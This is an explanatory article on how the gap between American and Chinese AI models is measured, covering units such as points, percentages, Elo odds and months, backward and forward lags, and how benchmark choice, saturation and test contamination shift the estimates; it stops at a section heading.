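# The US-China AI capability gap: how it is measured and whether it is narrowing

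## What is being compared, and the answers in circulation

The US-China AI capability gap is the difference in ability between the best AI models from American developers and the best from Chinese ones. Nearly all published measurements concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which increasingly carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. American models have been ahead for as long as anyone has measured carefully. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States. The dispute is over the size of the lead and whether it is shrinking. In late 2022, some experts put it at three years or more (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Estimates published in 2026 range from "effectively closed" to nine months.

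### Models, benchmarks and weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the frontier in August 2025, but by May 2026 it was the comparison point for a Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. A country's frontier is the highest capability its own developers have reached. The gap is the difference in capability between the two national frontiers, and the lag is that difference expressed in months.

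Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are the usual way to measure the gap between AI models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used nine of them to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of them, OTIS-AIME-2025, consists of 30 advanced high-school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Another, PortBench, gives the model a command-line program to rewrite in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private so developers cannot train on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on OTIS-AIME-2025 and 44% on PortBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and 78%, so the gap was 3 points on the first test and 34 points on the second.

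Readers also need to distinguish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, from closed models, which are available only through their owners' services. Chinese companies mostly publish their weights and American companies mostly do not, as Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*. The open-closed comparison overlaps with the US-China comparison but is not the same, although plenty of press coverage treats the two as interchangeable. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, while Alibaba sells its newest large model, Qwen 4, only as a closed service. Epoch AI's figures for the two gaps also differ. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

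### The developers

Five American companies matter most here: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which some news reports now call SpaceXAI. The Chinese field is more crowded:

- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- DeepSeek shook stock markets in January 2025 with its R1 model. It released V4.1 Flash in September 2026.
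- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. GLM-5.3 followed in August.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Its Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the top Chinese model in Stanford's comparison of March 2026.
- MiniMax is a start-up that has concentrated on agentic coding, meaning programming work that the model carries through many steps by itself.
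- Xiaomi, the smartphone maker, had two models among the ten most used on the platform OpenRouter in early October.

As of early December 2026, the strongest released American model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the strongest Chinese one is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is open-weight. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) gave their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results, as 65 and 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

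### The answers published in 2026

Newspapers in both countries have repeated the answer in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, publishes the gap as a percentage, which has fallen several times during the year. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported the June figure, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported the October one. CAISI and Epoch AI measure the gap in months, as do the estimates from the end of the year. Those include the one from Tom's Hardware, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* from the policy newsletter ChinaTalk, and a running count by the research engineer Sebastian Raschka, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026)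 summarised in Japanese.

| Source and date | What it compared | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI, data from March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by human votes | "Effectively closed"; US ahead by 2.7% |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models, on CAISI's test suite | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026, via ChinaTechNews.com | Top models of each country, by benchmark score | 6%, down from 9% in May |
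| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026, via The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model, on the LiveBench ranking | 3% |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese models and the American frontier, on Epoch's index | 7 months; lowest 4, highest 14 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, from several estimates | Up to 9 months |
| ChinaTalk, late 2026 | Released models, with an allowance for unreleased ones | 6 to 7 months, plus about 2 |
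| Raschka, December 2026, via HeadTopics | Open-weight and closed models, on a fixed index | Mostly 2 to 6 months at release |

The nine-month figure from Tom's Hardware deserves less weight than the others because it is a forecast of the gap if American defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) hold Chinese developers back further. It starts from two lower figures, Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and Epoch's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5.

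The answers differ in unit, tests, models and date, which the following sections cover in turn. Comparing the two current leaders shows how much these choices can change the result. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 28% below Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka uses an early Artificial Analysis index, which he keeps fixed so that old and new models stay comparable. There Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, a difference of 8%. Measured in time, the gap was 93 days on 3 December, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 that long before. The same count gave 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It rose because four weeks passed without a stronger open-weight release, while the Chinese model stayed the same.

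Estimates of how far its predecessor, Kimi K3, trailed the US frontier depend on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Raschka's fixed index gives 95 days. In July, someone could have cited a real calculation about Kimi K3 to argue for either a near-tie or a five-month lead.

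The date of a comparison matters more than usual because both sides release models every few weeks. In mid-July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. The model ranked third on Artificial Analysis that month. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

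The estimates also compare different sets of models. Raschka's count includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days behind at release) and Amazon's Ergo (175 days), so it is not a direct measure of China's lag. Stanford's 2.7% gap is between closed-weight models. The best open-weight model in the same data, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 3.4% behind.

### Why policymakers want the number

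The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chow describes Washington as having fixated on the gap for years. People use the gap to judge whether the restrictions are working. The Business Times, reporting Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure, treats it as a reason to question whether the controls are useful. To explain a widening gap, Tom's Hardware points to new American rules against renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Neither inference is safe, because the gap alone does not show how far behind China would be without the controls. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the committee that the controls have slowed Chinese developers in the near term by limiting their computing power, but have also pushed China into building its own chip industry.

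Since September 2026 the number has also been used to judge how much AI companies can slow development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should slow down, and that the American lead limits how much they can. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he writes in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". On this reasoning, Epoch's estimate of seven months would leave room for a substantial slowdown, while Stanford's "effectively closed" would leave almost none.

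There are two objections to the budget. ChinaTalk argues that the lead would not shrink month for month, because Chinese developers depend on following American ones. It estimates that without American models to learn from and methods to copy, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If so, slower American progress would also slow China's. Qian doubts that the measured gap drives the decision whether to slow down. On a trip to Washington she heard several people say that the US should get further ahead first and would then feel more comfortable about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She points out that Epoch's index has shown China well behind all along, with little effect on the belief that China is about to win.

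If she is right, a better measurement will not settle the argument. It would still be useful for Amodei's version, which needs at least a rough size for the lead, and for people worried about misuse, who need to know how much warning they have. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed its hacking abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. That is about four months between a capability appearing behind an American company's safeguards and a similar one appearing in a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, a model eight months behind handles tasks about a quarter as long.

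### Who has a stake in the answer

Several of those measuring the gap have an interest in the result, and the American laboratories' interests conflict. A large lead helps Anthropic and OpenAI sell expensive closed models while they prepare for stock market listings, but a threatened lead strengthens the case for export controls and for action against distillation. In his essay, Amodei calls for the lead to be as large as possible.

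CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which describes it as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate Chinese models. These ties are a reason to check its estimate of an eight-month gap carefully. In its favour, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate is also close to Epoch's average of seven months, though their similar statistical methods make the agreement less convincing.

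Chinese developers also evaluate their own models. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about two months behind the Americans, while CAISI put it eight months behind. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, cited low estimates of the gap from Bloomberg Intelligence (3%), Stanford (2.7%) and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University ("two to three months"). It did not mention Epoch or CAISI, but it quoted a former head of a Chinese government research academy on weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use, which some Western coverage that week left out. In July, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses, and made one of the new models behind the claim.

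## How to define the gap: points, percentages or months

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap can be stated correctly in several units, which can give different impressions of its size. In data from 1 September, Epoch AI scored Kimi K3 at 157.3 on its capability index and Claude Fable 5, the American leader in July, at 162.5. That is a gap of 5.2 points, or 3%, or a little under five months, since American models had passed Kimi K3's level in February. Artificial Analysis also rates models against each other on a test of office work, and on those ratings Claude Fable 5 should beat Kimi K3 about 54 times in 100.

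### Points and percentages

The simplest method is to subtract one score from the other, but this only works if both were measured on the same scale, and scales change. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported a score of 57 for the model on the firm's Intelligence Index. In November the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its methodology in between, not because the successor is worse, so the two scores can't be subtracted.

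Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and every other score is relative to those. Kimi K3's 5.2-point gap is about a quarter of the distance between them. Epoch AI has compared an eight-point gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but such comparisons become outdated. In October 2025 it likened seven points to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but that step is only 2.9 points in the September 2026 data.

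A percentage gap is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which Epoch's index does not have. On that index, GPT-4, from March 2023, is 22% below Claude Fable 5. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 28% below Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing these percentages would wrongly imply that GPT-4 was closer to the frontier of mid-2026 than the best Chinese model was to the frontier at the end of that year.

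A test scored from 0 to 100 has a zero point, which a percentage gap needs, but it also has a maximum score. If one model solves 95% of the tasks and another solves 97.5%, the first scores 2.6% lower but fails twice as many tasks. As both models approach 100, the percentage gap shrinks, even if the gap on harder tasks outside the test does not.

The Bloomberg Intelligence figures are percentages of this general kind. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, and that it fell from 9% to 6% in June after a single release, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, took first place in agentic coding. Without a record of how fast the American score was rising, a reader can't tell whether that one-third drop represents two weeks of catching up or three months.

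### Odds

An Elo score avoids the problem of the missing zero because only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). On AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of input files, Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 at 1543 and Claude Fable 5 at 1574. The 31-point difference gives the 54% win probability above. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was rated 727 points below Kimi K3 and should beat it in fewer than 2 of 100 comparisons.

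Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all of those odds unchanged but shrink the percentage gap between the top two from 2.0% to 1.2%. Elo gaps should therefore be quoted as odds rather than percentages. The odds don't show whether two evenly matched models are both good or both bad. They also leave out speed and cost. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

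Developers like to count wins instead. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12. A count like this leaves out the margins, so a win by half a point offsets a loss by thirty points.

### Months

Dividing a gap in points by the leader's rate of improvement gives the lag in months. Epoch AI found that the American frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Earlier models had been gaining 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, Kimi K3's 5.2-point gap is a lag of 4.4 months, but at 6 points a year it would be more than ten months.

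Months are the best unit for comparing the gap across tests, because a lag in months can be worked out for any test with a long enough record of American scores. People also use months when they argue about slowing down AI development. But the ability gained in a month varies, so if American progress speeds up, the gap in points grows even if the lag stays at seven months.

The lag also grows each day without a better Chinese release, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. So the lag at release, which Raschka reports, is usually shorter than the daily average, which Epoch reports for the two countries.

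### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American model. When people quote a lag without saying which they mean, they nearly always mean the backward-looking one, because calculating it takes only past scores. scaling01 points out that the forward-looking lag is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

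Suppose both frontiers improve at constant rates and China is *G* points behind. The backward lag is *G* divided by the American rate, and the forward lag is *G* divided by the Chinese rate. If the gap is 7 points and both countries gain 14 points a year, both lags are six months. If China gains only 10.5 points a year, the backward lag is still six months but the forward lag is eight.

A gap in months can mean how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now (the backward lag), or how long Chinese models will take to match today's American models (the forward lag). The two are easy to confuse. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a careers non-profit, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago. It then tells readers to expect whatever worries them about the most powerful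 American AI "from China about six months later". That forecast follows from the measurement only if Chinese developers move as fast from here as the Americans did over the past six months, which might be roughly true. Anyone planning for a particular dangerous capability needs the forward lag, which is more uncertain than the backward lag.

### Reading between releases

New models come out every few weeks and rarely tie, so there is usually no American model whose score exactly matches a given Chinese model's. An analyst can use the nearest American model above it, which understates the lag, or the nearest one below, which overstates it. Interpolating between the two release dates gives an estimate in between. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a smooth trend to each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the two curves.

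On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. From those dates, scaling01 puts the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months, and interpolating gives 1.5. The fitted curves give 2.9 months because the Chinese curve also includes earlier, weaker models.

The author prefers the curves because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing. The curves also smooth over any real jump, which could misrepresent Kimi K3 if its unusual size had changed the pace. The author doubts that it had, since the one or two breaks in trend over the past five years had nothing to do with model size. The single-model figure describes Kimi K3, while the curves describe Chinese developers over a longer period, so I would not call either one "the gap" without saying which it is.

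Epoch AI uses a more forgiving rule for the US-China comparison. It takes the best Chinese score on each day and measures the lag from the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 gives a lag of 4.4 months, because GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6, just over a point better. If Kimi K3 had scored 157.6, the two would have counted as equal, moving the date to late April and cutting the lag to 2.8 months. A quarter of a point therefore changes the lag by more than six weeks, while Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 is five points wide, from 154.7 to 159.7.

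To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI recalculates scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. By this rule, the average lag for January to May 2026 is four months. It is six months if the open model's central score has to be higher. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The six-month figure therefore fits the gap in points better, and the widely quoted four months is generous to open models.

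### Who stands for a country

A comparison based on one company's model can easily miss the best Chinese model, because the lead changes often. In Epoch AI's September data, the Chinese record changed hands five times between the end of March and mid-July 2026, going from Moonshot to Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and back to Moonshot. CAISI's estimate of eight months was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Epoch scores 1.8 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier. At the American rate of progress, that difference equals about a month and a half. CAISI used its own tests, which may rank the models differently, but Epoch's figures suggest that its estimate is a better measure of DeepSeek's lag than of China's.

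A study by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, found that open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV reported this as China catching up with the US, although the study compared open and closed models, not countries. The difference matters little in this case because the open-weight models in question, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese. Epoch AI also finds that the open-closed gap and the US-China gap look similar.

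The gap between open and closed models is a poor stand-in for the US-China gap when an American model leads the open-weight field. In the summer of 2024, open-weight models were close behind the frontier, but Chinese models were further back. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 in July, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released ten weeks earlier. The best Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored 125.3, roughly level with the GPT-4 of March 2023.

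The open-weight lag also fails when the best Chinese model is closed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Epoch AI lists as available only through the company's service, held the Chinese record for a week in the spring of 2026. That was too short to matter, but Alibaba has since kept Qwen 4 closed too. If more Chinese companies do the same, the open-weight lag will overstate how far behind China is.

### Kimi K3, worked through

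Epoch had not yet published a full score for Kimi K3 when scaling01 wrote the essay, so the author estimated one. Converting the model's Artificial Analysis score into an Epoch score gave 158.3. After Epoch released some preliminary benchmark results, the author combined them with Moonshot's own and got 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. Counting back from 16 July gives a gap of 5.3 months to the first and 4.4 to the second. The interpolated gap is also 5.3 months, because 155.5 is almost exactly GPT-5.3 Codex's score. The two trend lines are 6.1 months apart.

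The author calculated the forward lag from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Epoch had no score for it, so the author converted one from Anthropic's version of the index and got 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, which gives a forward lag of eleven months.

Those eleven months are not directly comparable with the six, because they are counted from April, more than three months before Kimi K3 came out. Counting from its release on 16 July gives a forward lag of 7.7 months.

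The forecast also depends on whether it follows the national trend or a single company's. Moonshot's trend reaches 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December, more than two months before the national trend does. These trends cannot all be right, because a country reaches a score as soon as one of its companies does.

Epoch AI's later score, 157.3, is 1.8 points higher than the preliminary one. The table shows the same calculation with the later score. It uses Epoch AI's American trend line and a straight line through the twelve models that set Chinese records, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3.

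| Method | Preliminary score, 155.5 | Epoch's later score, 157.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Back to the nearest American model above, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Back to the nearest American model below, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Interpolated between the two | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Chinese trend line against American trend line | 6.1 months | 7.8 months |
| Forward to a score of 161, from 7 April 2026 | 11 months | 11 months |

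The range from the two nearest models is unchanged because the new score falls between the same pair, which is partly luck. In Epoch's data from late May, GPT-5.3 Codex has 155.9 instead of 156.2, and the preliminary score of 155.5 would have fallen below it. The next model down would then have been GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, and the top of the range 7.1 months.

The distance between the trend lines grew even though Kimi K3's score went up, partly because American scores also rose. Claude Fable 5 went from 160 in July to 162.5 in September. Kimi K3 is also only one of twelve points on the Chinese line, which stands at 154.2 in mid-July, three points below the model's score. The blogger thezvi had noted in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend, and took this as a sign that the model was about what one would expect for its size. The later score makes it look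 more like a jump above the trend.

The forward lag in the last row is probably too short because it uses Mythos Preview's score of 161, which is on July's scale. If that score rose by 2.5 points, as Claude Fable 5's did, the Chinese line would not reach it until the end of May 2027, nearly 14 months after Mythos Preview's launch.

As of early December 2026, there is little evidence that any Chinese model has reached Mythos Preview's level. Kimi K3 had the highest Chinese score in Epoch's September data, almost four points below Mythos Preview's 161. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5, launched in late September, by six to seven months. That would put GLM-5.3 level with the American frontier of February or March, which was between 156 and 159.

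Kimi K3.1 Pro has a better claim to have matched Mythos Preview. The first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro on the fixed index that HeadTopics describes was Claude Fable 5.1, from the start of September. That implies Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 puts within a point of Mythos Preview. On this reading, a Chinese model reached roughly that level in early November, seven months after Anthropic did. But the index belongs to the Artificial Analysis family, whose tests favor Moonshot's models, as the two lags for Kimi K3 show. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not match Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale, where the earliest of the forecast dates, 23 December, is still to come.

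## How to choose and run the tests

Kimi K3's lag is longer on Epoch's index than on Artificial Analysis's, partly because the two indexes include different tests. Developers have more freedom than either organisation because they can see their results before deciding which to publish.

### The tests developers pick

Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which scaling01 sorted into 12 on agentic tasks, 12 on vision, 8 on coding and 3 on reasoning and knowledge. The author found no results on dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) Kimi K3 needs to reach an answer. The only mathematics came from MathVision, whose problems include pictures, and from questions within two general exams, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Moonshot's model card includes one long-context test, AA-LCR, although the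 author listed such tests as missing.

Moonshot's list of tests included little mathematics, and this mattered. When Epoch ran its own FrontierMath problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 concludes that the list supports a narrower claim, that Kimi K3 is comparable to the American frontier models at coding. That seems fair, since the coding tests included two with long tasks, ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon.

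American developers choose their own tests too. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes how the company compared its model with four American rivals. Where Meta had both a rival's published score and its own rerun, it used whichever was more favourable to the rival. This rule protects rivals from a botched rerun, but Meta still chooses the tests.

Even people with no model to sell can pick tests that give a surprising answer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) chose four tests of agentic work for the research firm SemiAnalysis and produced most of the scores themselves. Kimi K3 came out ahead of Claude Fable 5, yet the firm still prefers Fable for its daily work. The researchers attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks. They had seen a similar mismatch between two American models, when GPT-5.2 outscored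 Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tests without being better to use.

### Tests that every model passes

In its study of open models, the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when all or most models have effectively solved it, and gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. RedMonk keeps saturated benchmarks in its charts to show how open models caught up in the past, but these tests can't distinguish between current models.

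Three of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro were saturated, and all three were based on high-school mathematics competitions. The table shows them alongside the three tests that separated the models most. GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap American model.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
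| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |

Every model scored between 90% and 100% on the three mathematics tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of two points. It trailed by an average of 35 points on the other three tests. A plain average of all six gives a gap of 19 points, so including the three easy tests nearly halves the gap even though the models are the same. CAISI's statistical model reduces this problem by also estimating how hard each question is.

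Saturated tests can also rank models in the wrong order. In CAISI's later table, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

### Leaked questions and training for the test

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because a popular benchmark often appears on the web pages that developers collect for training. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not the later tuning that turns them into assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete test questions and their reference answers when neither was in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit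 for leaked questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

This check needs access to the base model, which companies that sell closed models generally don't publish, so it can't show whether the leading American models are any cleaner.

Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. Much of the later stage of training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a practice environment and a program rewards correct results. Cloutier and colleagues say that developers can easily raise their scores on a public benchmark by building environments that closely mimic its tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market in which the leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and the companies following them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He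 expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test that an environment can copy.

A model learns almost nothing it can use elsewhere from leaked answers. Practice on similar tasks builds some real skill, so a score raised this way is only partly misleading. Lambert presumes that leading Chinese developers focus "slightly more" on benchmarks than the top American laboratories because they want to appear close behind the Americans. But he considers their models strong, and calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their position to overfitting alone.

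### Public tests against private ones

If leaks and targeted practice raise scores on public tests, the gap should be wider on tests whose questions developers can't see. Ihle and colleagues (2026) checked this for open and closed models in *How far behind are open models?* Håvard Ihle runs one of the private tests, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The link aggregator Backlist (2026) listed his announcement of the study on 28 May, so the study predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

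The paper uses 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, mostly with data collected by Epoch AI. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five points apart, and measures the time between the release of the first closed model to reach each threshold and the release of the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass several thresholds, and DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open model to pass them, so the gap for each is 4.3 months. The paper dates each measurement to the open model's release and draws smoothed curves through about 110 of them.

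Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the authors had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would probably have reached a threshold first. If so, they usually dropped the measurement. They sometimes overruled Opus, always to keep a measurement it had rejected.

Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Counting only the Chinese open models gave nearly the same result back to July 2024, so the figures also roughly measure China's lag.

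The authors suspect that developers of open models fail to filter all the test data from their training data, train towards the tests, or both. But all three benchmarks that the authors classed as "reasoning" were private, and the gap was widest on those, so open models could also just be weaker at that kind of reasoning. They think the tests' secrecy is probably the more important factor, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

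Several flaws probably make the private gap look too wide:

- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems.
- The ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' own servers during testing, while open models usually receive them on other companies' machines.
- The first model over a threshold is often a lucky one, and benchmarks tend to test more closed models than open ones.

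Among the public tests, most scores for GSM8K and MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, came from the developers, as did every open-model score counted for Humanity's Last Exam. This self-reporting may make the public gap look too narrow, so the true ratio of the private gap to the public gap is probably below two, though the private gap still looks larger.

The 8-to-10-month figure is also not the lag of the best open model, because a model that passes several thresholds at once gets a measurement for each, including old ones that closed models passed long before. When a reader asked how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could appear ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, the reply was that it was closer to the frontier than that, but had closed a gap that had stood for about ten months. Lags on the public tests are measured the same way, so the difference between the lags on the two kinds of test is more reliable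 than either figure by itself.

The private tests had also covered few recent Chinese models. The same reader said that METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, had last evaluated a Chinese model in November 2025. CAISI's score of 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 would have added several measurements of the gap, some of about five months and others of eight to nine. The study left the score out because CAISI runs the test differently, but the reply conceded that scores like it could change the result.

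### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

CAISI made a similar comparison for one model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of two months. On CAISI's own tests, it was about level with GPT-5, a lag of eight months. Those tests covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, were held out.

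Each description fits a different part of CAISI's results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by one to five points on the three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions. It was one point behind on GPQA Diamond and five behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bug fixes. On the remaining three tests, it was 14 to 17 points behind. A company that published only the first six results could honestly say its model was close to Opus 4.6.

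Leaked questions can't fully explain the difference, because one of the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on that test from a subset of the tasks. All three tests require either many steps of work or solving unfamiliar kinds of puzzles, which suggests a real weakness that DeepSeek's selection of tests left out.

Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had the same problem. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only 4 points behind Opus 4.6 but 12 behind Opus 4.8.

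### Whose published scores are inflated

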